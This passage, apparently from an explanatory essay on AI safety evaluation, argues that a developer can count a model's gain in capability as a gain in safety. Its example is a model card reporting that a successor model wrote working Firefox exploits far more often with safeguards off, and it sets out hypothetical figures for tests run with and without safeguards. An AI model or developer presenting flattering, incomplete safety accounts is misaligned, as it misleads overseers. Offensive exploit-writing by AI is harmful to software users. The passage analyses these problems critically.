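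Counting a gain in capability as a gain in safety is the hardest kind of gaming to spot, and a developer may do it unintentionally. A successor that is a better programmer will probably write fewer insecure lines of code, which reduces that risk. But the same skill may make it better at attacking other people's software, a risk that the coding agent's register doesn't list. Opus 5 was Anthropic's most aligned model to date on the company's automated audit, but with its safeguards off, it also wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser in 52.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported both results and did not use the audit to justify a lower risk rating.

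Bowen and colleagues offer the most direct remedy, publishing results with and without safeguards. Anthropic does some of this in its card for Opus 5, which includes hacking tests with the safeguards off and separate tests of the safeguards. To compare models cleanly, a developer would have to run the same tasks both ways. Suppose the first coding agent completes 10% of a set of hacking tasks without safeguards and 1% with them, and its successor completes 80% without and 4% with. The developer could truthfully say that its safeguards had become twice as effective, since they let through 1 in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, down from 1 in 10. But with safeguards on, the successor would still be four times as likely as the first agent to complete an attack.
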